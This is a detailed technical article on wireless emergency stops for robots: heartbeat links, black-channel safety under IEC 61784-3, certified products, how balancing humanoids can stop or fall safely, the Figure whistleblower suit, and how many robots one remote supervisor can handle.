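A wired emergency stop runs a current through closed contacts, and the machine stops if a button press or a cut cable interrupts that current. The wireless version replaces the current with a heartbeat, a repeated message that nobody has pressed the button. The robot also stops if the messages no longer arrive, whether because the battery died, the transmitter broke or the person wearing the button drove out of range.

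The industrial supplier Dold sells a handheld stop that works this way. According to Tidwell (2026), in *Dold Launches RE 6900 Wireless Safety System for Industrial Cells*, the system continuously checks its two-way radio link and triggers a safe shutdown if the link fails. In FSoE, a safety protocol for industrial networks, damaged messages have the same effect as missing ones. A timer puts the device into a safe state after several bad check codes in a row, according to Control Engineering's *Black-channel approach to functional safety*.

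The processor that reads the stop button's contacts has to generate a new heartbeat message each time. If the radio chip generates the heartbeat instead, it continues after that processor has crashed, and the robot keeps walking even when someone presses the button.

A heartbeat also doesn't show that anybody is paying attention, so a second version of Dold's system uses an enabling switch with three positions. The machine may move only while the operator holds the switch in the middle position. It stops if she lets go or clenches her hand in fright.

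### Carrying a safety message over an ordinary radio

Nobody can prove that a radio link in a home will work at every moment, because walls, people and other devices affect the signal unpredictably. Engineers therefore treat the link as a "black channel", meaning they assume nothing about it and put all the safeguards into the devices at either end. The international standard IEC 61784-3 describes this approach. *Testbed for Functional Safety-Relevant Wireless Communication Based on IO-Link Wireless and 5G* (2022) points out that the channel itself then needs no safety validation.

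The standard covers eight ways communication can go wrong, according to iTeh Standards' summary, *IEC 61784-3:2021*. *5.3 Safety measures*, from the industry body OPC Foundation, matches each one to safeguards for the foundation's own protocol. The examples below apply them to the father's button.

| Error | Example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Noise changes "stop" into "run" | Check code |
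| Repetition | A router sends an old "run" again | Sequence number, time limit |
| Wrong sequence | A "run" from before the press arrives after "stop" | Sequence number |
| Loss | "Stop" never arrives | Sequence number, time limit |
| Delay | "Stop" arrives three seconds late | Time limit |
| Insertion | An extra "run" turns up between two messages | Sequence number |
| Masquerade | An ordinary message passes for a safety message | Sequence number, sender identity, check code |
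| Wrong address | The neighbour's "run" reaches this robot | Sender identity |

The time limit needs the most care. If a congested router holds every message for three seconds and then delivers them in order, the numbers are correct and the messages arrive at regular intervals, but the robot is acting on information that is three seconds old. One solution is for the robot to send the button a number and start a timer. The button has to return that number before the time runs out. The robot measures the delay on its own clock, so the button's clock needn't match it, but the limit now has to cover the journey in both directions.

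A check code is a number that the transmitter calculates from the rest of the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the results differ. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a randomly garbled message has roughly a one in 4.3 billion chance of passing. The OPC Foundation gives an upper limit of one in 2.5 billion for this chance in its protocol.

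The standard recommends that communication account for no more than 1% of the dangerous failures the target SIL allows, according to *Testbed for Functional Safety-Relevant Wireless Communication*. SIL 3 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per ten million hours, so the recommended limit for communication is one per billion hours. If the link produces one garbled message an hour, the OPC Foundation's limit works out to one undetected error every 2.5 billion hours, or one every 285 years across 1,000 robots running day and night.

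This calculation depends on errors being fairly rare, so the protocol makes the safety function practically unusable when errors occur more than once in 6, 60 or 600 minutes, depending on the SIL. *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (2024) adds a cryptographic code to detect messages that have been deliberately manipulated. Any other disturbance should at worst stop the robot.

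A poor radio link therefore makes the robot less useful rather than more dangerous, at least as long as stopping is safe.

### How often the robot stops for no reason

The time a robot should wait without receiving a message before it stops is a compromise. Suppose the button sends a heartbeat message every 50 milliseconds and 1% of the messages get lost independently. If a single missing message stopped the robot, it would stop every five seconds on average.

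If the robot waits for four missing messages in a row, the timeout is 200 milliseconds. The chance that four particular messages all get lost is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. Multiplying that by the number of messages per day gives 0.017 false stops per robot-day, or 17 a day in a fleet of 1,000. Waiting for one more message adds 50 milliseconds to the timeout and makes false stops a hundred times rarer.

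Real radio losses come in bursts. A metal fridge or a crowd of people can block the signal for half a second, and then ten messages in a row are lost. Suppose that losses still average 1%, but that after each lost message the next one is lost half the time. Bursts then last two messages on average, and 8,640 of them begin each day. One in eight lasts four messages or more, so the robot stops 1,080 times a day, or once every 80 seconds. The last column of the table uses this pattern.

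| Missing messages before a stop | Timeout | Distance walked at 1.4 m/s | False stops per robot-day, independent losses | False stops per robot-day, losses in bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 ms | 14 cm | 170 | 4,320 |
| 3 | 150 ms | 21 cm | 1.7 | 2,160 |
| 4 | 200 ms | 28 cm | 0.017 | 1,080 |
| 5 | 250 ms | 35 cm | 0.00017 | 540 |
| 20 | 1 second | 1.4 m | Practically none | 0.016 |

The 50% is an assumption, and a good link may do much better. An engineer can't choose a timeout from the average loss rate alone. She has to walk the robot through the building and record how long the gaps last. If they often last half a second, she can improve the link, for instance by adding a second radio on another frequency, or accept a longer timeout, which lets the robot walk further before it stops.

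*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes a humanoid kept in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres, served by a single wireless access point. The robot never had to switch between access points, which can cause gaps in communication, so the researchers could set a shorter timeout. A robot that carries laundry from the basement to a bedroom may have to switch several times.

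Factories have traditionally used much shorter limits. *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (2018) gives a message interval of 4 to 8 milliseconds for portable control panels and a typical timeout below 30 milliseconds. Those limits are hard to meet by radio because they allow only a few lost messages.

Heartbeat losses can also affect many robots at once. If 1,000 robots depend on heartbeats from one server, a half-second fault there stops all of them, whereas a few people can handle 17 false stops spread over a day.

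### Certified products

Several companies sell wireless stops with a SIL 3 certificate. FORT Robotics, which makes safety controls for robots and mobile machines, launched its Wireless E-Stop Pro in January 2026. According to the company's announcement in RoboticsTomorrow, *FORT Robotics Launches Wireless E-Stop Pro*, a worker can wear the device and stop a machine from up to 200 metres away over long-range Bluetooth. The machine needs FORT's receiver, the Endpoint Controller. FORT says a third party certified the device, but the announcement doesn't name the certifier.

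Cattron's Safe-E-Stop clips to a belt. Cattron's product page, *Safe-E-Stop*, lists a range of 100 metres in typical use and a 14-hour battery life. The device vibrates when the battery is low, the signal is weak or the connection fails, so the wearer can walk back into range before the machine stops. Up to five workers' devices can be linked, but the features that avoid radio collisions support only four.

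Conductix-Wampfler makes Jay RadioSafe for fleets of driverless vehicles. One transmitter broadcasts a continuous signal, and the vehicles stop when somebody triggers a global stop. The company told Hoist Magazine that this works for an unlimited number of vehicles, which is plausible because the transmitter doesn't need a separate connection to each one.

| Product | Certification, as stated | Stated range | What one press can stop |
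|---|---|---|---|
| FORT Wireless E-Stop Pro | SIL 3, certifier not named | 200 m | Machines with FORT's receiver |
| Cattron Safe-E-Stop | SIL 3, TÜV Nord | 100 m | Equipment on the connected emergency stop system |
| Jay RadioSafe | SIL 3 and PL e, TÜV Süd | None given | Every vehicle in the fleet |
| Dold RE 6900 | SIL 3 and PL e, certifier not named | None given | One machine or a group |

The certificates are better evidence than the rest of the advertising because an outside body has to examine the design before issuing one. FORT's claim that its link holds up among competing radio signals has no such backing. Automated Warehouse's *FORT Robotics releases Wireless E-Stop Pro for industrial environments* attributes the claim of "minimal risk of signal drops" to the company. SIL 3 doesn't measure how often signals drop, because the standard doesn't count a false stop as a dangerous failure,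 so a product could stop a robot every 80 seconds and still keep its certificate.

### What SIL 3 does not cover

The SIL 3 rating covers the path from the button to the receiver's output, but not the person, who has to notice the toddler and press the button. It doesn't guarantee that the radio link will hold, only that the robot will stop if the link is lost. The stated range doesn't account for what the person can see. A worker 200 metres away in a warehouse can stop a robot hidden behind three rows of shelves, but she can't see when it needs to be stopped.

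The certificate also doesn't cover the robot's reaction. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* adds up the delays in a stop and separates the steps that can be certified from those that could not. Assessors can evaluate the steps from the light curtain to the radio transmission in the usual way. The researchers could measure the reception on the robot and the mechanical stop, but nobody could certify them because the humanoid's own stopping system had no certification.

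The failure rates of the parts add up, so the robot's own stopping function can contribute more to the total than all the other parts combined. If a wireless link fails dangerously once in 50 million hours and the robot's stopping function once in 200,000, together they fail dangerously about once in 199,000 hours, which is only SIL 1. A perfect link would raise that to only 200,000 hours.

A stop button in a phone app has further weaknesses. A touchscreen has no pair of contacts that open independently, the phone may suspend the app in the background, and the owner may be on a call. If the app sends a message only when she presses the button, a lost message leaves the robot moving. If it sends a heartbeat instead, the robot stops whenever the phone loses its connection, such as when her train enters a tunnel. The button is useful for pausing the robot, but it can't serve as an emergency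 stop, which has to work at all times.

A professional control room has better equipment, and the black channel approach doesn't rule out the internet. In Control Design's *How autonomous machinery is driving wireless safety* (2023), FORT says companies can use its Endpoint Controller to command machines on or off site. But the time limit still has to allow for the signal's round trip. At the 150 milliseconds each way that Waymo reports for its American centres, a number takes 300 milliseconds to go out and come back, so a robot with a 200-millisecond limit would never be allowed to move. With a one-second limit, the robot would walk up to 1.4 metres after the connection failed before it started to brake.

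### The allegations against Figure

A lawsuit against Figure concerns the certification of an emergency stop. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, filed it in the federal court for the Northern District of California on November 21, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He says Figure fired him that September because he warned executives about its robots.

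Published summaries of the complaint agree that it accuses Figure of dropping work on the emergency stop, but they describe that work differently. According to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, Gruendel tried to get a stop button added to protect employees who work near the robots, and the company cooperated at first but then more or less abandoned the effort. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* lists an emergency stop certification among the safety features that Figure allegedly removed or downgraded. The law firm DDG writes in *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that Gruendel recommended keeping a certified emergency stop and, a few days before he was fired, warned in writing about the end of safety certification efforts.

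The complaint also gives Gruendel's reasons for wanting the button. It alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door and narrowly missing an employee. From impact tests in July 2025, he calculated that the robot could hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

Figure denies the accusations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his claims were "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Gruendel is asking for a jury trial.

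Even if the allegation is true, Figure's robots may have had a working stop button. An uncertified button may stop a robot every time someone tries it, but a few hundred successful tries can't show that it fails less than once in ten million hours. Certification requires engineers to work through what happens when a contact welds shut or a processor crashes, faults that routine use rarely reveals. A company that buys a certified wireless button still has to do this analysis for its own robot.

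### One robot, a zone or the whole fleet

Stopping a single robot causes the least disruption, but someone has to choose the right one. A remote supervisor watching six video streams can press the wrong button, and a warehouse worker who sees a robot coming at a colleague has no time to read its number. A zone stop halts every robot in an area, such as an aisle, so the worker doesn't have to identify the robot.

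Zones need a reliable rule for which robots belong to them. If a robot has rolled from aisle 3 into aisle 4 but still takes its stop signal from aisle 3, the button in aisle 4 doesn't stop it. If the robot's navigation software decides which zone the robot is in, that software is part of the safety function and needs the same proof as the rest of the function.

A fleet-wide stop makes sense when all the robots share a fault, such as a bad software update, or when a building is on fire. But it stops each robot wherever it is. One may be holding a pot over a lit hob, another may be blocking the only exit, and two-legged robots may fall. If stopping is hazardous for one robot in 100 at any given moment, stopping 1,000 robots would create about ten hazards at once. An accidental press would create the same hazards.

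A less drastic command is often safer. FORT says its Endpoint Controller can command up to 30 machines at a time to stop, pause or crawl. After a bad software update, a home robot could put down what it is holding and move out of the doorway before switching off its motors, provided this routine is simple enough to work when the policy doesn't. Designers might also have robots leave the escape routes before stopping in a fire.

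The designer also has to decide what a home robot does when the supervisor's heartbeat signal is lost but no stop command has arrived. If the maker relies on the supervisor to keep people safe, the robot has to stop, because she may be pressing the button at that moment. If the robot is safe enough without her, it can finish its current action, such as putting a bowl on the counter, and then wait.

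### Starting again

Resetting an emergency stop must not restart the robot, so restarting takes a separate command. The button stays down mechanically until somebody resets it, so if the father presses it while the connection is down, the first message that gets through afterwards still carries the stop command.

The robot shouldn't resume automatically when the heartbeat returns. If it did, it would stop and start every few seconds at the edge of the radio's range, and someone might step in front of it during a pause. Some safety functions allow an automatic restart, but even for those, the OPC Foundation requires a person to acknowledge the fault after certain communication errors. If a bad link stops a robot 1,080 times a day and each restart takes a supervisor 20 seconds, she spends six hours a day on that one robot.

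Conductix-Wampfler advertises that an entire fleet can restart quickly and easily after a stop by Jay RadioSafe. A quick restart saves money in a warehouse, but people walk into the aisles after a fleet-wide stop to find out what happened. A technician may be lying under a vehicle to free a jammed wheel when a colleague at the other end of the building restarts the fleet. Someone has to check each area before a restart. Where several people have linked stop buttons, nobody should be able to release a stop that another person triggered.

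Checking is harder in a home, because the supervisor sees only what the robot's cameras show, and the toddler may be sitting behind the robot. If a person needs five minutes to check each of 1,000 stopped home robots, restarting them all takes 83 hours of work, or more than eight hours for a team of ten. Restarting them in small groups spreads out the work and means that any remaining fault affects only a few robots.

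A robot with a learned policy needs one more precaution when it restarts, because it may still have the rest of its old plan in memory. The scene may have changed during the stop, for example if a parent took a laundry basket out of the robot's hands or a toddler moved. The robot should delete the old plan, look at the scene again and make its first movements slowly, while someone nearby keeps a hand on the stop button.

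## What a stop does to a robot that must balance

A standing humanoid falls over when a wireless stop cuts its power, even if the button, radio link and receiver all work. A wheeled cart stays where it is because its brakes lock when the power is cut.

A cart with widely spaced wheels stays upright without power, but a humanoid has to keep balancing. Its centre of mass sits high above two small feet, so the motors in its ankles, knees and hips must keep correcting its posture. Engineers call such a machine dynamically stable. If a stop cuts the power, the robot's knees buckle. Brakes in the joints would keep it up only if it were standing squarely on both feet, and if they locked in the middle of a step, it would fall over.

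The energy of the fall is the robot's mass times gravity times the height of its centre of mass:

E = m · g · h

A 30 kg robot with its centre of mass at 0.9 m releases about 265 joules when it falls, and a 90 kg robot with its centre of mass at 1 m releases about 880. Both figures are slightly too high, because the centre of mass of a robot lying down is still some centimetres off the floor. The 35 kg laundry robot had 34 joules of kinetic energy at walking pace, but its fall would release about 310. A robot moving slowly enough to bump into a toddler harmlessly can still injure her badly by falling on her.

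The fall is also quick. A stiff robot of that height takes about 1.6 seconds to hit the floor if it is leaning by one degree when it loses power, and about 0.9 seconds if it is leaning by ten degrees.

### Three ways to answer a stop command

| Response | What must still work | For how long | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut power at once | The switch that cuts the power | An instant | The robot falls wherever it stands |
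| Lower the body, then cut power | Battery, motors, joint and tilt sensors, computer, balance software, then the switch | Probably a few seconds | The robot falls on the way down or kneels on someone |
| Keep balancing under monitoring | Everything needed for lowering the body, plus the monitor | Until someone takes over or the battery runs low | A fault or a push makes it fall minutes later |

Cutting the power is by far the easiest response to prove reliable. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, by researchers at Siemens, cites an ordinary machine in which two monitored switches cut the power and fail dangerously about once in 690 million hours. But Nathan Bivans, the technology chief of FORT Robotics, warns in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that the robot's fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. FORT sells alternatives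 to such stops, but the fall energies support his warning.

A robot can make a category 1 stop by lowering its body before cutting power, which leaves it in a posture that needs no power. This best fits the definition of a safe state, but the robot needs time and a clear patch of floor.

The Siemens researchers chose to keep their robot, a Unitree G1, balancing when it stops. They broke its radio link in four ways, three times each, and every time it came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but twelve trials without a fall are still compatible with a fall rate of one in five. The robot can stand like this only while its battery lasts. ISO permits only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, and both end with the power off, so an emergency stop can't end with the robot balancing under power.

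How fast a humanoid can stop depends on where it is in its stride. With both feet on the floor it can brake quickly, but with one foot in the air it has to finish the step first. An abrupt stop can tip the robot over, so a slower stop is sometimes safer.

### When the control system is at fault

A controlled stop uses the same computer, sensors and balance software that may have caused the emergency. If the supervisor presses the button because the robot is reaching for a knife, the balance software is probably fine and can lower the body. But if a faulty tilt sensor is making the robot stagger, the software uses the same wrong reading when it tries to lower the body. The supervisor may not be able to tell the two cases apart on her screen.

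Designers can reduce the problem with a separate, simple safety controller. It could give the balance software a few seconds to lower the robot, then cut the power if the robot isn't down. Engineers can prove that such a controller will switch off the motors, but not yet that the robot will be kneeling when it does, because nobody has established how often the balance software fails.

Some researchers train a monitor to judge whether a stop can succeed. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a stopping policy for the G1 and two estimators, one for the chance of stopping upright and one for how close the robot will come to falling. The robot tries to stop upright only if both estimates have been good for the last tenth of a second. Otherwise it switches to damping, in which the motors only resist movement and the robot sinks to the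 floor.

In simulation, the stopping policy succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement. It became unreliable at speeds of 2 to 3 metres per second. On a real G1, the researchers triggered the stop near the riskiest moment of each movement. The robot fell in 5 of 90 attempts on the three easiest movements and in 28 of 30 on the hardest. They hadn't recorded the robot's posture, so they inferred the falls from the estimators' own readings.

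In a set of 16,161 simulated stops, 797 would have ended in a fall if the robot had always tried to stay upright. Under the cautious rule, the robot attempted only 31 of these, but it also gave up on 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. It therefore went to the floor in about 14% of cases instead of 5%. The rule is worth using only if a damped fall does much less harm than a failed stop, and Long and colleagues call their own fall response "intentionally simple".

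*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar monitor whose accuracy depended on the floor. When the simulated floor had more grip than in training, the robot could trip as it braked, and the monitor detected 75% of unsafe states, down from 89%. A monitor tuned on smooth tiles may therefore miss more unsafe states on a rubber mat.

They also argue that a detection rate above 99% meets the requirements of SIL 2, but the evidence is weak. The monitor reached that rate only in simulation, at a setting that also flagged 38% of safe states as unsafe. On the real robot it recognised 94% of unsafe states. A SIL also has to cover crashed computers and broken sensors, which a detection rate on test cases doesn't measure.

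### What makers have built

One of Agility Robotics' humanoid robots collapsed while stacking boxes at a trade show in 2023, and a video of the fall spread widely. According to *Built for the Real World*, the company's history of its humanoid Digit, the third generation of the robot had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot to guard against radio faults, but the robot could fall when communication with the controller failed.

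Agility then put the safety controller on board, as a dedicated industrial computer that can intervene when the main control system makes a mistake. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* gives its rating as performance level d. heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that Digit also gained a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling over. The robot can now respond to a lost link by itself. However, the rating applies to the safety controller but not the legs, and Agility still kept its deployed robots behind barriers.

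Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is supposed to work without them. It weighs 129 kg, so with its centre of mass at 1 m, a fall would release almost 1,300 joules. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* reports that its sensors watch for people and that it can go round them, stop or sit down. A separate safety controller triggers the response when someone comes too close. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. This is sensible because kneeling removes much of the robot's fall energy before anyone is next to it. But early access only starts in 2027, so there is no record yet of how often it works.

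Digit 5 detects people with a computer from NVIDIA, part of a safety platform called Halos for Robotics. The computer has a safety processor with its own power supply and clock, physically separate from the part that runs the AI. NVIDIA gives the example of a forklift that loads trailers. When cameras around the loading area detect a worker stepping in, the safety processor reactivates the forklift's onboard protection. The forklift can then brake and stand still. Halos can make the decision to stop more reliable, but Digit's legs still have to carry out the stop and keep the robot balanced.

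Other makers reduce the harm of a fall instead. Fall energy is proportional to mass and height, so making a robot lighter and shorter helps. Padding has a limited effect, because the average force of an impact, as a multiple of the robot's weight, is roughly the height of the fall divided by the distance the padding compresses. Absorbing a 90 cm fall with 5 cm of foam alone would take an average force of about 18 times the robot's weight, so the legs have to absorb much of the energy as they fold.

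A wide wheeled base avoids most of the problem, as long as it doesn't brake too hard. It stays upright if its deceleration is below g · b / h, where b is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front wheels and h is the height of the centre of mass. If b is 25 cm and h is 60 cm, the limit is 4.1 m/s². Stopping from walking pace in one second requires a deceleration of 1.4 m/s², but stopping in a fifth of a second requires 7 m/s², and the robot tips over. A base that balances on two wheels falls like a humanoid. Wheels work well on flat warehouse floors, but most can't climb stairs.

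### Falling on purpose

When a fall is unavoidable, a robot can still influence how it lands. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to recognise such falls on a G1 and a second policy to take over when it detects one. On average, the network detects the fall about 0.4 seconds before impact. The robot then pulls in its legs to bring its hips down first, turns to land on its torso and braces with its elbows.

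The researchers pushed the real robot, let it step off a 30 cm platform and tripped it while it ran at 3 metres per second. Using motion capture, they measured a peak impulse (force multiplied by time) of 286 newton-seconds over a tenth of a second with their method, 22% less than the 367 measured when the robot only damped its joints. They don't report how many falls these two values are based on. The paper's headline figure, 68% less contact force, comes from simulation and compares the method with a robot that keeps trying to walk while it falls.

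A category 0 stop makes a balancing robot go limp and fall, which appears to be a poor choice. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), robots whose motors gave no torque did worst on all three measures of damage. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) found the highest accelerations and joint forces in a passive collapse.

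All of these experiments measure damage to the robot. In training, Meng and colleagues penalised impacts on the head and hands 2,000 times as heavily as impacts on the torso, because the head and hands are expensive and fragile. Their policy doesn't use cameras, so the robot would brace its elbow on a small child just as it would on the floor. The policy also works reliably only on level ground, but a falling robot could do the most harm on stairs.

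### A box, a hot pan or a person's arm

Sun and colleagues had their G1 take an object from a conveyor, carry it and put it down. The risk of a failed stop was low while the robot walked, but peaked while it picked up or placed the object. Their stopping routine moves both arms to a standard position regardless of what is around them, so the arms could hit something even though the legs stood still.

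Carrying an object also affects balance. If a 35 kg robot holds a 5 kg box 40 cm in front of it, the box moves their combined centre of mass 5 cm forward, and the robot leans back to compensate. If its hands open during the stop, the robot is suddenly leaning too far back. The falling box is also a hazard. Digit 5 is built to lift 22.7 kg repeatedly, and a box of that weight dropped from one metre lands with about 220 joules of energy.

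A robot holding a hot pan should not kneel when it is stopped, because kneeling brings the pan down to the height of a toddler's face. It should keep balancing until the pan is back on the hob. Stopping safely is harder when the robot is holding a person's arm. If it is steadying an old man on his way to the bathroom, cutting its power can pull him down with it, and freezing leaves him held by a hand that he may be unable to open. A grip that gives way when he pulls would help in both cases.

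The right stop therefore depends on what the robot is holding, and the safety controller would need reliable information about the load. In 2025 Melonee Wise, then Agility's product chief, listed payload control among seven unsolved safety problems for humanoids (Tech Briefs, 2025).

### On the floor

Ken Goldberg has warned about robots that thrash as they try to get up. Cutting the power is the best response at that point, because a robot lying on the floor can't fall any further. A safety controller could use simple measurements to detect when a robot is down. Long and colleagues, for instance, count a robot as down when its base is lower than 36 cm or tilts by more than about 46 degrees.

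The robot shouldn't get up automatically after a fall. Standing up takes at least as much energy as the fall released, and the limbs have to push hard from a posture that may be new to the policy. Getting up therefore needs the same check and separate command as any other restart.

A person standing near a thrashing robot may not be able to stop it. In September 2026 a Chinese humanoid kicked its developer during a demonstration and knocked the remote control out of his hand, as Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) reports, citing Reuters. He was unhurt. An enabling switch that he had to keep squeezed would have stopped the robot when it left his hand, but an ordinary transmitter would keep sending its heartbeat signal from the floor.

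A robot lying still isn't always safe either. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a robot that ran into a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and erupted in sparks. If a robot has fallen on someone, cutting its power leaves its weight on them. One adult can probably roll a 35 kg robot aside, but not a 129 kg one.

### What the supervisor's button can do

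When a supervisor presses the stop button, she only requests that a balancing robot enter a safe state. The robot has to reach that state on its own, because her command arrives about three seconds after she first sees the problem, while the fall detector in *SafeFall* gives 0.4 seconds' warning. She also can't keep the robot upright by controlling it through a headset.

The supervisor may press the stop button at any moment, so the robot has to stay in states from which a stop will work. Sun and colleagues propose that their monitor trigger the stop itself before the robot leaves those states. A maker can also limit walking speed to well below 2 metres per second and keep the robot from carrying boiling water past people. The supervisor shouldn't have to judge from a camera picture whether the robot is mid-step.

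False stops also matter more, because a lost heartbeat that would only annoy a cart's owner can make a humanoid fall. If 3.6% of stops fail, as in Long and colleagues' simulation, the 17 false stops a day in a fleet of 1,000 robots with good radio links would cause a fall every day or two. One robot with the bad link, at 1,080 false stops a day, would fall about 39 times a day. Housework is gentler than many of the recorded movements, so the real rate may be much lower, but a tenth of it would still mean about four falls a day in the home with the bad link.

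## How many robots one person can supervise

A supervisor can help only one robot at a time. She may have to free a stuck bowl, or check the room before a robot that has stopped or fallen can start again. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise without any of them waiting too long, therefore depends on how often the robots need help and how long the help takes each time.

### The fan-out formula

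Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it works well enough while nobody attends to it. The other quantity is the interaction time, which is how long a person needs to get the robot going again. Together they give the share of her time that one robot takes up, which the two researchers call robot attention demand:

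attention demand = interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

If one robot takes up a fortieth of her time, she can look after 40 of them, so fan-out is the inverse:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If a robot needs three minutes of help every two hours, its neglect time is 117 minutes and the fan-out is 120 / 3 = 40. A fleet of 1,000 such robots makes 500 help requests an hour, which is 25 hours of work, so it keeps 25 people busy on average. Doubling the time between requests would halve that number, and so would halving the time each one takes. Better tools for supervisors can therefore save as many staff as a better robot policy.

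In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood use activity time instead of neglect time. Activity time is how long a robot keeps working effectively before it needs a new instruction. The two can differ a lot. Tau's cleaning robot may mop for half an hour without instructions, but its operator watches it the whole time in case it gets too close to someone. She could supervise many mopping robots if activity time were the only limit. But if people's safety depends on her watching, the robot's neglect time is zero and the fan-out is one.

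The formula also assumes that the supervisor is free whenever a robot needs help and can start helping immediately. In practice, she first has to understand a kitchen she may never have seen. If that adds a minute to the three, the fan-out drops from 40 to 30, and the 1,000 robots need about 33 people instead of 25. Researchers have since extended the formula to include waiting and the time it takes to switch between robots. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model and reports that it is more accurate than earlier ones.

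### Calls that overlap

With exactly 25 people for 25 people's worth of work, nobody has time to catch up after a busy spell. Erlang C, the telephone companies' standard formula for working out how many spare people a call centre needs, assumes that calls arrive at random, independently of each other, and vary in length. For the 1,000 robots, which make 12,000 calls a day, it gives these results.

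| People on duty | Share of time they are busy | Calls that have to wait | Average wait | Calls a day that wait over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 96% | 78% | 2 min 21 s | 6,700 |
| 28 | 89% | 46% | 27 s | 2,000 |
| 30 | 83% | 25% | 9 s | 570 |
| 35 | 71% | 4% | Under 1 s | 17 |

A few spare people greatly reduce waiting, but only in a large team. Someone working alone with 20 of these robots is idle about half the time, yet calls still wait about two and a half minutes on average because some come while she is helping another robot. Fifty people sharing 1,000 robots, the same ratio, almost never keep a robot waiting.

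The assumption that robots call for help independently matters most. If all 1,000 robots call at once, 30 people need about 100 minutes to get through the 3,000 minutes of work, and the average robot waits 50 minutes. A faulty software update or a citywide power cut could cause this. The power cut might also switch off the home routers, and then the robots couldn't call at all.

The average number of busy people is therefore a poor measure of safety, because it doesn't show how bad the worst hour is or whether a robot can wait safely through it. If ten of the 1,000 calls are urgent and the team answers in order of arrival, the urgent ones also wait 50 minutes on average. Thirty people could answer all ten at once if the robots marked those calls as urgent, but a robot can do this only when its software recognises the danger.

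Even ordinary calls for help keep a supervisor from watching for hazards. Suppose she watches six of these robots, and each needs three minutes of steering every two hours. For any one robot, she is busy with the other five for 15 minutes out of every 120. If each robot creates, once in 1,000 hours, a hazard that only she can stop, as in the earlier example, one in eight of these hazards arises while she is looking elsewhere. That is one every 8,000 robot-hours, even if her attention never lapses, while SIL 1 allows one dangerous failure every 100,000 hours.

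### Published ratios

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, close to the fan-out of the invented robots above. The agents only answer questions, although Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* describes them as "overseeing" the cars. After each question, an agent returns to a shared pool, and the next question may come from a different city.

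The ratio is also rough, because some of the 3,000 cars are charging or under repair at any moment, and some of the 70 agents deal with collisions. Ride figures give a better idea of how much help the cars can get. Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week, or about 2,400 an hour, so if all 70 agents were busy every minute, they could spend about 106 seconds on each ride. The true figure must be lower, since the agents need spare time to answer quickly.

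Telexistence, a Tokyo start-up, has a smaller operation that is closer to how home robots are run because its operators steer the machines. Its robots restock shelves in the back rooms of Japanese convenience stores. When a robot drops or misplaces an item, a remote operator uses a VR headset to take control and fix the problem without involving the shop's employees, according to the robotics journalist Mike Oitzman. These operators work for Astro Robotics in Manila, and each manages 50 robots in a shift, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Remote Filipino Workforce Rescue Famed Japanese Convenience Stores*.

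The other published numbers suggest fewer than 50 robots per person. Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*, which summarises a report by the news site Rest of World, says there are around 60 workers. Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*, which quotes the same report, adds that they monitor the robots around the clock and that Telexistence has put robots in over 300 stores since 2022. If the 60 workers each work 40 hours a week, about 14 are on duty at a time, or one for every 21 stores. An undated job advert, Astro Robotics' *Robot Operator*, mentions only "over 100 stores", which would mean one worker for every seven stores. Fifty may be the most robots that one person handles on a busy shift.

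The workers step in about 4% of the time, according to Slashdot, but it is unclear what this is a percentage of. If each robot needs a person for 4% of its working hours, the fan-out is 25, and a worker with 50 robots would on average have two needing help at any moment. If the robots fail on 4% of items, one person may be able to supervise 50. A robot that shelves 25 bottles an hour would then need help once an hour, leaving the worker 72 seconds for each call. A dropped can in a back room can also wait, which may explain how the company manages with so few people.

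| Fleet | Robots per person on duty | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Tau's home cleaning robots | 1 | Steers and watches throughout the visit |
| Telexistence's shop robots | 50 as reported, 7 to 21 calculated from staff and stores | Monitors, and steers after a mistake |
| Waymo's robotaxis | 43 at most | Answers questions from the cars |

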